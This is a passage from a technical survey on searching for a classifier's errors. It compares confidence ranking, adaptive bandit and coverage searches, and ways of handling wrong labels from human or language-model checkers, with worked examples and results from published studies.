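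All of these are well below the 0.88 and 0.91 for the text classifiers in Li and colleagues' tests, which were smaller models trained for their particular task. The datasets differ, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. With an AUROC of 0.66, 500 checks in the imaginary pool of 10,000 would find about 65 errors instead of 230.

Having Qwen reason before it gave a label made the label's probability almost useless for finding its errors. The reasoning has probably already determined the answer by the time the model writes the label, so the model gives that label a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

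Stated confidence has a different weakness, in that models use very few distinct values. On one set of 872 film reviews, Qwen gave only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. After setting aside the 205 least confident answers, the rest were 97.9% accurate, with about 14 errors. The next 140 answers contained about seven of those errors but all had the same stated confidence, so a searcher could only check them in random order.

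Merdjanovska and colleagues break such ties by using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible digit. Suppose a model writes "95" with a probability of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8 as the first digit, and the second digit is certain. The new confidence is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 5 = 93. This method gave hundreds of distinct values on every dataset, but it separated Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones only slightly better, raising its average AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670.

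The same problem affects many models. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine language models on yes-or-no tasks, in 25 combinations of model and dataset. The median number of distinct confidence levels was six, and the most common level typically covered 58% of the answers. GPT-5-nano gave every answer the same level, so its stated confidence can't be used to rank them. Asking models for three decimal places made the scores less informative in all six combinations tested.

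Sun and colleagues also asked each model ten narrower questions about every input and trained a small model to combine the replies into a score. The combined score had a median of 228 levels. But on a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, the single stated number did better in 12 combinations and the combined score in 10. The combined score can also change the predicted label, so it is partly a new classifier and not just a new ranking of the original classifier's errors.

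*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) recounts that earlier studies disagree about which source of confidence is best. One found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities from sampling answers, another favored token probabilities for less common questions, and a third favored agreement among repeated answers. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the remaining answers as they set aside the least confident ones. For Qwen, agreement among answers ranked first of five methods when they joined the points with straight lines, but last when they used steps, which don't assume that accuracy rises gradually among tied answers.

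### Testing the ranking with a pilot sample

The evidence supports using confidence to choose which labels to check first when the classifier was trained for its task, reports a probability for each category, and receives inputs like those it was trained on. It gives much less reason to rely on a prompted language model's stated confidence, or on any classifier's confidence when someone may have altered the inputs to fool it. In those cases, and whenever labels are expensive, the searcher can check a small random sample to see whether the ranking works before spending the rest of the budget on it.

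The sample has to be random. One taken from the front of the queue contains no confident predictions to compare with the doubtful ones.

After checking the sample, the searcher counts the pairs of wrong and right predictions in which the wrong one has lower confidence, adds half of the ties, and divides by the number of pairs. If confidence had no connection with errors, the result would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about

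√[ (m + n + 1) ÷ (12 × m × n) ]

where m is the number of wrong predictions in the sample and n the number of right ones. With 10 wrong and 90 right, the standard error is about 0.10, so an AUROC above 0.7 is unlikely to be luck. With 30 wrong and 270 right, it is 0.06, and anything above about 0.62 is good evidence that the ranking helps. The precision depends mostly on the number of errors, so an accurate classifier needs a larger sample. The same sample can compare several scores, such as a language model's stated confidence and the probability of its label.

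A good AUROC doesn't rule out a group of confident errors, because a few errors ranked last hardly change the average. The searcher should also compare the number of errors among the confident predictions with the number their confidence implies. In the example pool, a random sample of 25 contains about 15 predictions with confidence 0.95. If that confidence were accurate, those predictions would include 0.75 errors on average, and three or more errors would occur less than 4% of the time. The true average is 2.5. A searcher who finds three errors among them, two of them white dogs, has good reason to stop following the ranking and check the other pale animals.

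## Whether adaptive search finds more than simple ranking or random checks

A pilot sample shows how well the classifier's confidence ranks its errors, but not whether a search that learns from each answer would find more. The most direct evidence on that comes from three groups of researchers who tested such searches on the same four tasks between 2016 and 2018 and reached conflicting conclusions. The classifiers had to label:

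- sentences about films as positive or negative
- sentences about films as subjective or objective
- Amazon reviews as positive or negative, after training on electronics and moving to books
- photographs as cats or dogs

In every test, the searcher looked only at inputs that the classifier had put in one chosen class with confidence above a threshold, usually 0.65.

### The first tests favoured the bandit

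Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their bandit with four simpler rules. One drew inputs at random, one ranked them by uncertainty, and two picked those farthest from the training data, which the bandit has no access to. On all four datasets, the bandit had the lowest regret, which is the reward a search misses by not always choosing the group with the highest expected reward.

On the photographs, every label costs the same, so a check earns 0.8 if it finds an error and loses 0.2 if it does not. A search that finds r errors in B checks therefore earns r − 0.2B, and with a fixed budget, each additional error found lowers regret by 1. On text, a search can also lower its regret by choosing short passages, but a label never costs more than a fifth of the value of an error.

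The bandit's choices on the photographs made sense given the training data, which had included white cats but no white or brown dogs. Three of its groups held white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. It checked few of the cats. It checked the chihuahuas often at first and stopped when none were left.

The experiments favored the bandit, though, because the researchers had planted clusters of errors. Their main results also used decision trees, which give the same confidence to every input on the same branch, so uncertainty ranking can only choose among tied inputs at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that their method also worked with other classifiers, including a neural network, so ties probably don't fully explain the bandit's advantage.

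### A rebuilt test with a different utility

Lakkaraju and colleagues had not released their code or data, so Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets. They scored each search by coverage utility instead of the number of errors. They also adapted the bandit to the new measure. It still chose the group as before, but then selected the input in that group with the highest expected gain in coverage.

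| Dataset | Coverage search's gain over the bandit | Share of the benchmark's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, subjective or objective | 24% | 63% |
| Film sentences, positive or negative | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The benchmark is a greedy search that is given the location of every error. The coverage search beat uncertainty ranking on all four datasets, and the bandit did worse than uncertainty ranking.

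Bansal and Weld expected the bandit to do badly, because its designers had not built it for coverage utility. Their result doesn't contradict the first tests, because the bandit may still have found more errors than uncertainty ranking while covering less of the pool.

Some of the coverage search's success came from using the classifier's confidence. On every dataset, the search did better when it based its starting estimates on that confidence than when it gave every input the same starting estimate.

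### A rerun favoured uncertainty ranking

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette ran their tests on Bansal and Weld's published datasets. A greedy search's results can depend heavily on where it starts, so they repeated each search on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs each, with a budget of 100 checks per search.

Uncertainty ranking now earned more coverage utility than the coverage search on all four datasets, apparently because it found more errors.

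Maurer and Bennette then compared four searches by the standardised discovery ratio. The results depended on the confidence levels at which each classifier was overconfident. On the two sets of film sentences, overconfidence was greatest at relatively low confidence, where uncertainty ranking starts, and all four searches had similar ratios.

On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, overconfidence was greatest among the more confident predictions. Maurer and Bennette's search, which fits a surrogate model to the answers, usually had the highest ratio on these two datasets. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both uncertainty ranking and the bandit. The bandit also used the answers to choose what to check next, but by this measure it did no better than uncertainty ranking, which is fixed in advance.

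The same pattern appeared when they scored searches by their own utility measure. Uncertainty ranking did slightly better than their search on the dataset of subjective and objective sentences, and about equally well on the dataset of positive and negative ones. Their search usually did better on the other two datasets, but its results varied more from sample to sample.

### Adversarial distance found higher ratios but fewer errors

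In 2020, Bennette and colleagues tested adversarial distance on the cat and dog images and on two new image datasets, of faces and footwear. They ran each search method, including uncertainty ranking and random checks, on 1,000 samples of 2,000 images each, with 50 checks per run. They recalibrated every classifier first so that general overconfidence would not explain the results.

After 20 checks on the cats and dogs, adversarial distance had found four times as many errors as the classifier's confidence implied, and after 50 it had found more than twice as many. The bandit, the coverage search, uncertainty ranking and random checks all found about as many errors as the confidence implied, and their results on footwear were similar. On faces, those four methods found nearly twice as many. The face classifier had learned from colour photographs and was labelling grey ones, which cut its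 accuracy from 98% to 81%, so even random checks found many unexpected errors.

But uncertainty ranking and the coverage search found the most errors. A search that checks confident predictions can have a high ratio of actual to expected errors and still find few errors. Suppose the 50 least confident images have an average confidence of 0.66. A calibrated classifier gets about 17 of them wrong, a ratio of 1. If another search checks 50 images with an average confidence of 0.88, about 6 errors are expected, so even with a ratio of 2.2 it finds only about 13.

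Adversarial distance found more errors than random checks, although the classifier was similarly confident on the images each method checked. Its advantage therefore came from something other than confidence. This doesn't show that learning from answers helps, because adversarial distance sets its order before anyone checks a label.

Bennette and colleagues tested the extended version in 2021 on the subjective and objective film sentences and on two new datasets, one of speech sounds and one of yeast. Each run checked 50 labels from a pool of 250. Adversarial distance had the highest discovery ratio on all three datasets but did not always find the most errors. On the film sentences, its ratio was about 1 and the other searches had ratios below 1, because the classifier was hardly overconfident.

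On the speech sounds, adversarial distance quickly reached a ratio of about 2. The surrogate-model search started slowly but eventually reached 2 as well. The bandit and the coverage search stayed close to 1. These tests did not include uncertainty ranking, so we can't tell from them whether any of the searches would have found more errors than a simple sort by confidence.

### Why the results conflict

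Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Each new search usually did best on the measure that its designers preferred.

| Test | Checks and pool | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | 20% of the pool | Regret | Bandit |
| Bansal and Weld | Test sets of up to 5,000 | Coverage utility | Coverage search |
| Maurer and Bennette | 100 of 1,000 | Coverage utility | Uncertainty ranking |
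| Maurer and Bennette | 100 of 1,000 | Discovery ratio | Surrogate model on two datasets, no clear winner on two |
| Bennette and colleagues, images | 50 of 2,000 | Errors found | Uncertainty ranking and coverage search |
| Bennette and colleagues, images | 50 of 2,000 | Discovery ratio | Adversarial distance |
| Bennette and colleagues, other data | 50 of 250 | Discovery ratio | Adversarial distance |

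Uncertainty ranking lost to the coverage search in Bansal and Weld's tests but beat it in Maurer and Bennette's. Both used coverage utility, so the choice of measure can't explain the difference. The size of the pool may be part of the reason. If a pool of 5,000 images contains a weak spot with 40 images, a random sample of 1,000 includes about 8 of them, and a sample of 250 about 2. With only 2, a search that learns from its answers has little left to find after its first success. Uncertainty ranking doesn't use clusters, so it loses less when the pool is small. The image classifiers also differed, with two convolutional layers in the earlier tests and eight in the later ones. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

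The features and grouping methods also differed. Lakkaraju and colleagues described each photograph by the patches it contained and grouped the photographs with their own method. Bansal and Weld compared raw pixels and used a standard clustering algorithm, which had separated errors less well in the original tests. Raw pixels are a poor guide to content because two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixel values if the dog has moved. Bennette and colleagues reused Bansal and Weld's code for the bandit, so the bandit's poor results may be due as much to the grouping as to the bandit itself.

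Even the cats-and-dogs test differed each time. Lakkaraju and colleagues searched the images labelled "cat", where the planted errors were the dogs that weren't black.

Bansal and Weld removed only black cats from the training data and searched the images the classifier labelled "dog". The removal was meant to make the classifier mistake black cats for dogs, but the first errors the best bandit policy found were mostly striped tabbies. Bennette and colleagues also removed black cats but searched the images labelled "cat", which would not include black cats mislabelled "dog". Their search mostly found pale dogs.

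### What the confidence threshold leaves out

The 0.65 threshold also puts uncertainty ranking at a disadvantage by removing the inputs it would check first. Suppose a calibrated classifier with two categories makes 1,000 predictions, with confidence spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and 250 of them are wrong. The threshold removes the 300 predictions below 0.65, including about 128 of the errors, or just over half.

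With 100 checks and no threshold, uncertainty ranking covers confidences from 0.50 to 0.55 and finds about 48 errors. With the threshold, ranking starts at 0.65 and finds about 33. A learning search that found 40 errors above the threshold would beat ranking under the same restriction, but it would find fewer errors than ranking the whole pool.

The threshold suits a user like the clinic, where a doctor already reviews every doubtful prediction, but not someone who wants to correct as many errors as possible. The tests on the four shared datasets all applied a threshold, so none of them shows that a learning search finds more errors than uncertainty ranking across a whole pool.

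### Tests on world models

Two studies from August 2026 tested newer search methods, but mostly on systems that are not classifiers. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. A robot can use these predictions to plan its movements, so a bad prediction can lead to a bad plan.

In the main test, the world model predicted what would happen as a simulated robot pushed a block towards a goal. The search could try 64 of 12,016 starting arrangements. A run succeeded if it found at least one arrangement whose prediction error exceeded a set threshold.

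| Search | Runs that reached the threshold | Average of the worst error found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.9% | 1.512 |
| Gaussian process with an uncertainty bonus | 40.6% | 1.547 |
| BasinLens | 54.7% | 1.572 |

BasinLens combines the Gaussian process with small changes to the worst arrangements found so far, such as moving only the robot. Both guided searches succeeded far more often than random search. The two guided searches succeeded in 35 and 26 of 64 runs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Their average worst errors differed only slightly, but the evidence for that difference was stronger (p = 0.003).

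Random search did badly because such failures were rare. If a fraction r of the arrangements exceeds the threshold, 64 random checks miss all of them with probability about (1 − r)⁶⁴. Setting this to 0.891 gives an r of about 0.2%, or about 22 arrangements in the whole set. This estimate is rough because it rests on only seven successful random runs.

Guidance helped less when the target was less rare. In another test, each search could check 32 of 431 arrangements to find any of the worst 5%. Random search succeeded 82.8% of the time and standard BasinLens 80.3%. Two variants that modelled how pairs of coordinates interact reached about 96%. In each of four tests on world models of Atari games, either random search or the Gaussian process did best.

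Each trial of a world model also provides more information than a label check, which shows only whether the classifier was right. The trial returns the size of the prediction error, so a moderately bad result can point towards a worse one. The tests also had no counterpart to the classifier's confidence, so they compared guided search only with random choice and other guided searches.

The study offers evidence that failures cluster even when nobody has planted them. From a set of 3,510 arrangements, Shi and colleagues took the eight worst that BasinLens had found and retested them and their nearest neighbours with new random seeds. The average prediction error was 1.25, compared with 0.55 around eight randomly chosen arrangements.

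### Tests on paired systems

Parashar and colleagues used results from a stand-in that was easier to test, such as a simulator, to choose tests for a system that was harder to test. They tried their search on a driving planner, a simulated robot arm, a real four-legged robot and a system that detects vehicles in road photographs. Only the vehicle detector is close to a classifier.

Random scenarios exposed failures in the driving planner 21–23% of the time, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count, while the guided search did so about 30% of the time. Leaving out the stand-in's results slightly raised the number of failures found, probably because those results were only weakly related to the real target's failures.

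On the four-legged robot, the guided search found failures in about 60% of its tests, compared with about 50% for another search. It found the most severe failures in 20% of its tests, while the other search found none. These averages come from only two runs of 30 tests each.

The robot arm experiment is a reason for caution in error search, because each trial ended only in success or failure, much like a label check. A version of the search without exploration did about as well as random choice. Parashar and colleagues explain that it relied too heavily on the failures that happened to be among its ten starting trials.

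The vehicle detection experiment compared only versions of the paper's own search. It used computer-generated copies of the road scenes as the stand-in. Coverage here is the average distance between the failures found, so higher coverage means more varied failures.

| Version of the search | Tests that found failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Full method without the stand-in | 14% | 0.79 |
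| Exploration only | 11% | 0.91 |
| No exploration, but varied batches | 30% | 0.60 |
| No exploration or variety | 32% | 0.48 |

The stand-in clearly helped in this task. The version that explored least found the most failures, but they were the most alike. The full method found a quarter fewer failures, but they were much more varied. It also found the most severe failures in 3% of its tests, compared with 1–2% for the other versions.

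The vehicle-detection results include no comparison with random choice or with the detector's own confidence. ProEval's tests on language models also lack a comparison with confidence.

### When learning from the answers pays

A simple calculation shows when a learning search should beat uncertainty ranking. Suppose the search divides the pool into K groups of equal size and makes m checks in each to find the group with the highest error rate. It spends the rest of its budget there. Let r be the average error rate of the pool, h the error rate of the worst group, and u the share of uncertainty ranking's checks that find errors. The learning search finds more errors if

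m × K × r + (B − m × K) × h > u × B

When h is greater than u, this rearranges to

B > m × K × (h − r) ÷ (h − u)

If the method divides a pool of 10,000 images with the same mix as the example pool into 20 groups of 500, eight groups come from A, ten from B and two from C. Suppose the average error rate is 20%, the worst groups' rate is 80%, and uncertainty ranking finds errors in 25% of its checks. With three checks per group, the learning search needs a budget of more than 60 × 0.60 ÷ 0.55, or about 65 checks, to find more errors than uncertainty ranking.

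With 60 checks, adaptive search has only explored and has found about 12 errors, while uncertainty ranking has found 15. With 200 checks, adaptive search finds about 124 errors, 12 while exploring and then 112 in group C, while uncertainty ranking finds 50.

This is somewhat optimistic, because three checks don't always identify the right group. Each group from C has a 90% chance of showing at least two errors in three checks, but each group from A also has a 16% chance. On average, about one of the eight groups from A will look as bad as a group from C, and the search will need a few more checks to tell them apart.

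The formula shows how far the errors must cluster, and what the grouping has to achieve:

- **The errors must be concentrated.** The worst group's error rate has to be higher than the yield of uncertainty ranking, not just above average, or no budget is large enough. On the film sentences, the classifiers were most overconfident in the places where uncertainty ranking already looked, so learning had little to add.
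- **The groups must be few relative to the budget.** If the method cut the same pool into 200 groups of 50, one check in each would use up a budget of 200 and find about 40 errors, fewer than uncertainty ranking.
- **The features must separate the errors from correct predictions.** If they can't tell group C from group B, the worst group left is A, so h is no higher than u.

The worst group also has to contain enough images to use up the remaining budget. If the pool contained only 40 such images, a search would find about 32 errors there and then have to check other images.

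The yield of uncertainty ranking also depends on the pool. For a calibrated classifier with two categories, the least confident predictions are wrong nearly half the time, so a group needs an error rate above 50% to be worth finding at the start of a search. If the pool includes only predictions above the 0.65 confidence threshold, the least confident ones are wrong about 35% of the time, so a learning search can more easily beat uncertainty ranking. The yield falls as the ranking moves to more confident predictions. A group with an error rate of 30% might not be worth looking for in the first 50 checks, but it could be by the time the ranking reaches predictions with confidence 0.9.

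## When the label used for checking is wrong

The methods described so far assume that the label from a check is correct. But the checker, the person or program that supplies the label, is sometimes wrong. If the checker is wrong and the classifier was right, their disagreement looks exactly like a classifier error.

### How many apparent errors are real

Suppose a task has two classes, the classifier is wrong about an input with probability p, and the checker is wrong with probability e, independently of the classifier. The two disagree if only the classifier is wrong, which has probability p(1 − e), or if only the checker is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)e. So

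share of apparent errors that are real = p(1 − e) ÷ [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

For a checker who is wrong 5% of the time, this gives:

| Error probability p | Apparent errors that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (group C) | 99% |
| 0.25 (group A) | 86% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 16% |

The share of false finds is half when p equals e. Searches for high-confidence errors mainly cover predictions with a p of about 0.05 or less, so half or more of their finds may be false. Extra classes barely help, since with ten classes and the checker's mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the share at p = 0.05 is still 51%.

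In a two-class task, if the classifier's prediction and the label used to check it are both wrong, they agree and the error goes unnoticed. This matters little where errors are rare, but in group C about 17% of the predictions that seemed correct would be errors.

Wrong labels can also make a calibrated classifier look overconfident. Such a classifier is wrong on 5% of its predictions at confidence 0.95, but this checker would report errors on 9.5% of them, a standardised discovery ratio of 1.9. At confidence 0.99 the ratio would be 5.9. The warning sign in a pilot sample would also be less reliable, because three or more apparent errors among 15 predictions at confidence 0.95 would occur 17% of the time, instead of less than 4%.

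### How one false hit misdirects a search

When a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like an error, uncertainty ranking adds one false entry to the list of errors, but the order of checks does not change. A rule that uses earlier results to choose later checks adds the same false entry and also directs later checks to similar examples.

Suppose a searcher has ten checks, looks only at predictions with confidence above 0.9, and always picks from the group with the higher p(x). In groups B and C, p(x) starts at 0.05, with a prior weight of 2. The searcher first checks a real cat in B. If the checker says "cat", p(x) in B falls to 0.03 and the searcher tries C next. Four times in five, the searcher finds a white dog there, stays in C, and finds about 7 errors in all.

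If the checker says "dog" by mistake, p(x) in B jumps to 0.37. It would take 20 correct predictions in a row to bring it back below 0.05, so the other nine checks all go to B, where they find 0.4 errors on average.

A searcher who allows for the checker's mistakes would do better. The first hit is only 50% likely to be real, so p(x) should rise to 0.20, the average of 0.37 and 0.03. The searcher would then move to C after five correct predictions, with four checks left.

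### More wrong labels, or wrong labels in worse places

Checkers are more reliable on some inputs than on others. Images that confuse a classifier may also confuse people, so searching for doubtful inputs may produce more wrong labels than random sampling would. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) studied this problem in active learning, where the labels are used to train a classifier.

Uy separates two ways wrong labels could harm uncertainty sampling. One is exposure, in which the method receives more wrong labels because it requests labels where mistakes are common. The other is location, since a wrong label near the boundary between classes may do more damage than one elsewhere.

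The experiments used three two-class datasets (breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals), with 100 repeated runs, up to 120 labels per run and average noise rates from 0 to 30%. In one condition, every label was equally likely to be wrong. In another, the average noise rate was the same, but labels were more likely to be wrong for inputs that were difficult for a separate model. To separate the effect of where the mistakes fell from the effect of how many there were, Uy added a control that spread mistakes evenly, at a rate matching the share of wrong labels that uncertainty sampling had collected under the difficulty-based noise.

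With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes). On the tumour data, difficulty-based noise cut this advantage by about a percentage point more than evenly spread noise did at six of the eight noise rates. The other two datasets showed no reliable difference. When exposure to wrong labels was matched, there was no reliable sign that the location of the mistakes did extra harm, and in two comparisons on the telescope data, difficulty-based mistakes did less harm than evenly spread ones. Uncertainty sampling still beat random sampling on average, even at 30% noise.

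That last result doesn't apply to a search for errors. A model trained on many labels can average out some wrong ones, but a searcher acts on each apparent error separately. The location result doesn't apply either, because it concerns what a model learns from its training data.

Error search is also vulnerable to wrong labels. If the checker is wrong on 15% of the doubtful images in group A instead of 5%, only 65% of the apparent errors there are real, down from 86%. Uy's noise was artificial, but the advice to measure mistakes in the labels actually collected, not just the average rate for the pool, applies equally here.

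### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Real test sets show the same effect on a large scale. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the original labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a later human relabelling. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among images that one standard network appeared to misclassify, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the test appeared to misclassify.

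Wrong labels are concentrated among the images that every classifier appears to get wrong. About 21% of the wrongly labelled images were counted as errors for all 66 classifiers, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Even when few labels are wrong, they can account for many of these apparent errors if the classifiers are more accurate than the labels. On CIFAR-10, people disputed only 0.8% of the labels, but about half of the few images counted as errors for the strictest groups of classifiers were wrongly labelled.

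Even when a label is wrong, the classifier may have made a different error. The relabelling may also contain mistakes. Guo used a second relabelling as well, which agreed with the first on 86% of images about whether the original label was right. According to the second, 69% of the 1,892 images had wrong original labels.

Wrong labels can make a classifier's errors look correct, as well as make its correct answers look like errors. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object appears in a picture. After the correction, the number of false positives counted for most models almost doubled on one part of the benchmark and fell on another.

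### Picking out suspect labels

When the budget is too small to recheck every label, the searcher has to guess which ones are wrong. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (Kapugama, 2025) proposes ISONOISE for a small-budget problem in software testing. A person labels up to 20 runs of a faulty program as passing or failing, and a decision tree learns from those labels to recognise the fault.

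ISONOISE looks for labels that the other labels contradict:

1. Set one labelled run aside. Make a slightly altered copy of it, and let the current tree label the copy.
2. Train a new tree on the other runs plus the copy, and see whether it gives the original run the same label as the person did.
3. Repeat this 20 times with different copies. If the new trees disagree with the person more than 15 times, the label is suspect.
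4. Train another tree on the labels that aren't suspect. Ask the person again about any suspect run that this tree predicts will fail or labels differently from the person.
5. After each corrected label, retrain and start again.

In tests on 552 faulty programs with deliberately flipped labels, ISONOISE found more than 67% of the wrong labels for most programs. It typically needed only slightly more second checks than there were wrong labels. It caught failures labelled as passes (over 70%) more often than passes labelled as failures (over 60%), although the latter correspond to false hits in error search. Kapugama also assumed that every second check gave the right label.

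In a search for classifier errors, a label that differs from the labels of similar inputs may be wrong, or it may be correct and the input unusual. A correctly labelled white dog among fifty similar-looking cats would have a different label from its neighbours, just as a mislabelled cat would. A high disagreement score is therefore a reason to check the label again rather than discard the image.

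### When a second check is worth more than a new input

Whether to recheck a hit depends on how much harm a false hit does. If only real errors count and false hits do no harm, rechecking adds nothing directly. But if an archivist "corrects" a label that was already right, the new mistake cancels out one good correction.

The table shows the results of 100 checks in a large pool when the checker is wrong 5% of the time. In the last two columns, the archivist gets an independent second check of every apparent error and accepts the error only if both checks agree.

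| Error probability p | Real errors, one check | False hits, one check | Real errors, hits rechecked | False hits, hits rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 23.8 | 3.8 | 17.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 76.0 | 1.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 |

At p = 0.05, rechecking raises the net gain from zero to 3.9 good corrections. At p = 0.25, it lowers the gain from 20 to 17.5, because the second checks would have found more errors on new inputs. Rechecking breaks even at p = 0.19 or so, or at about 0.30 if the checker is wrong 15% of the time. So hits among confident predictions are usually worth rechecking, but hits in a group already known to be full of errors are not.

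When a search learns from its results, there is also reason to doubt the first hit in a new group, because that hit may decide where many later checks go. Rechecking the same image would expose most false hits. Checking a similar image may be better, since it tests whether there is a cluster and could find another error. After one real hit, the next image is an error 78% of the time in group C and about 4% of the time in group B. But a similar image does not show whether the first prediction was wrong, so the archivist would still need to recheck the first image before changing its label.

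Repeat labels are less useful for comparing two classifiers. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with two classes and a large enough budget, the best way to identify the more accurate classifier is to label more inputs once each. A majority vote of three labels strengthens the signal from each input by a factor of at most 1.5, while using three times as many inputs improves precision by a factor of √3 (about 1.73). The result can fail to hold if the wrong labels systematically favour the worse classifier or if new inputs are expensive.

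For training, the evidence on repeat labels is mixed. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) found that they helped on 5 of 12 datasets when annotators were right only 55% of the time. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) spent 20% of a fixed budget on second labels for randomly chosen examples. This did little for a model trained on random examples but visibly helped one trained on examples picked by active learning, where a wrong label does more damage.

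### Inputs on which competent people disagree

A second check helps only if the checker's mistakes are accidental. Suppose instead that 60% of competent readers call a film review negative, 40% call it positive, and the classifier labels it positive. A single checker would report an error 60% of the time. More checks would measure the split more precisely, but neither reading would be a mistake.

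Searches for a classifier's errors tend to collect inputs whose labels may be wrong. Guo examined a set of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people, and called the official answer disputed if fewer than five of them gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all the questions, but for 66% of those that all six tested models got wrong.

One way to handle these cases is to keep the full distribution of annotators' answers. For one vehicle, the new annotations in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) show 69% support for "van", 8% for "truck" and 22% for "can't solve". A searcher could count a prediction of "truck" for that vehicle as a likely error, and list the film review, with its 60–40 split, separately as disputed.

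This takes several labels per input, but only for part of the pool. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to the items they are most likely to disagree on. In *Minority Reports* (2025), Liao, Klugmann and colleagues skipped more than 35% of repeat labels in tests on two image datasets and kept more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts.

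### Language models as checkers

A language model can label inputs far more cheaply than a person. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether several models provide independent second checks. Nine models from seven families labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people.

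The models tended to fail on the same items. If every pair of k judges has an error correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these items also divide people, so part of the remaining 9% may be dispute and not error.

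Mistakes the checker shares with the classifier are worse for error search, because they hide the classifier's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. A model used as a checker would pass those answers as correct. In group C, a checker that had also learned to tell cats from dogs by colour would confirm the wrong label "cat" for all eight errors.

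Newer models still miss many wrong labels. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check image labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on, 86% of the labels both models flagged were wrong, and they caught 68% of the wrong labels. On a different set of difficult photographs, they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

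If the aim is only to estimate the error rate, a searcher can correct for an imperfect checker. Let s be the share of real errors that the checker flags and f the share of correct predictions that it flags by mistake. Then

true error rate = (apparent error rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the whole example pool, a checker who is wrong 5% of the time would report 23 errors on average. The formula then gives (0.23 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 20%, which is the true error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the checker's error rates on a sample that people have also labelled. Those people may also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for their mistakes if their error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the model's. Neither correction identifies which of the 23 reported errors are false.

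*Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) uses a cheap, unreliable checker to help decide where to search, but counts a find only after an expensive, exact check confirms it. In error search, a language model could screen thousands of predictions and people could check the ones it flags. People would also need to check a random sample of the predictions it passes, to find errors that the model and the classifier share.
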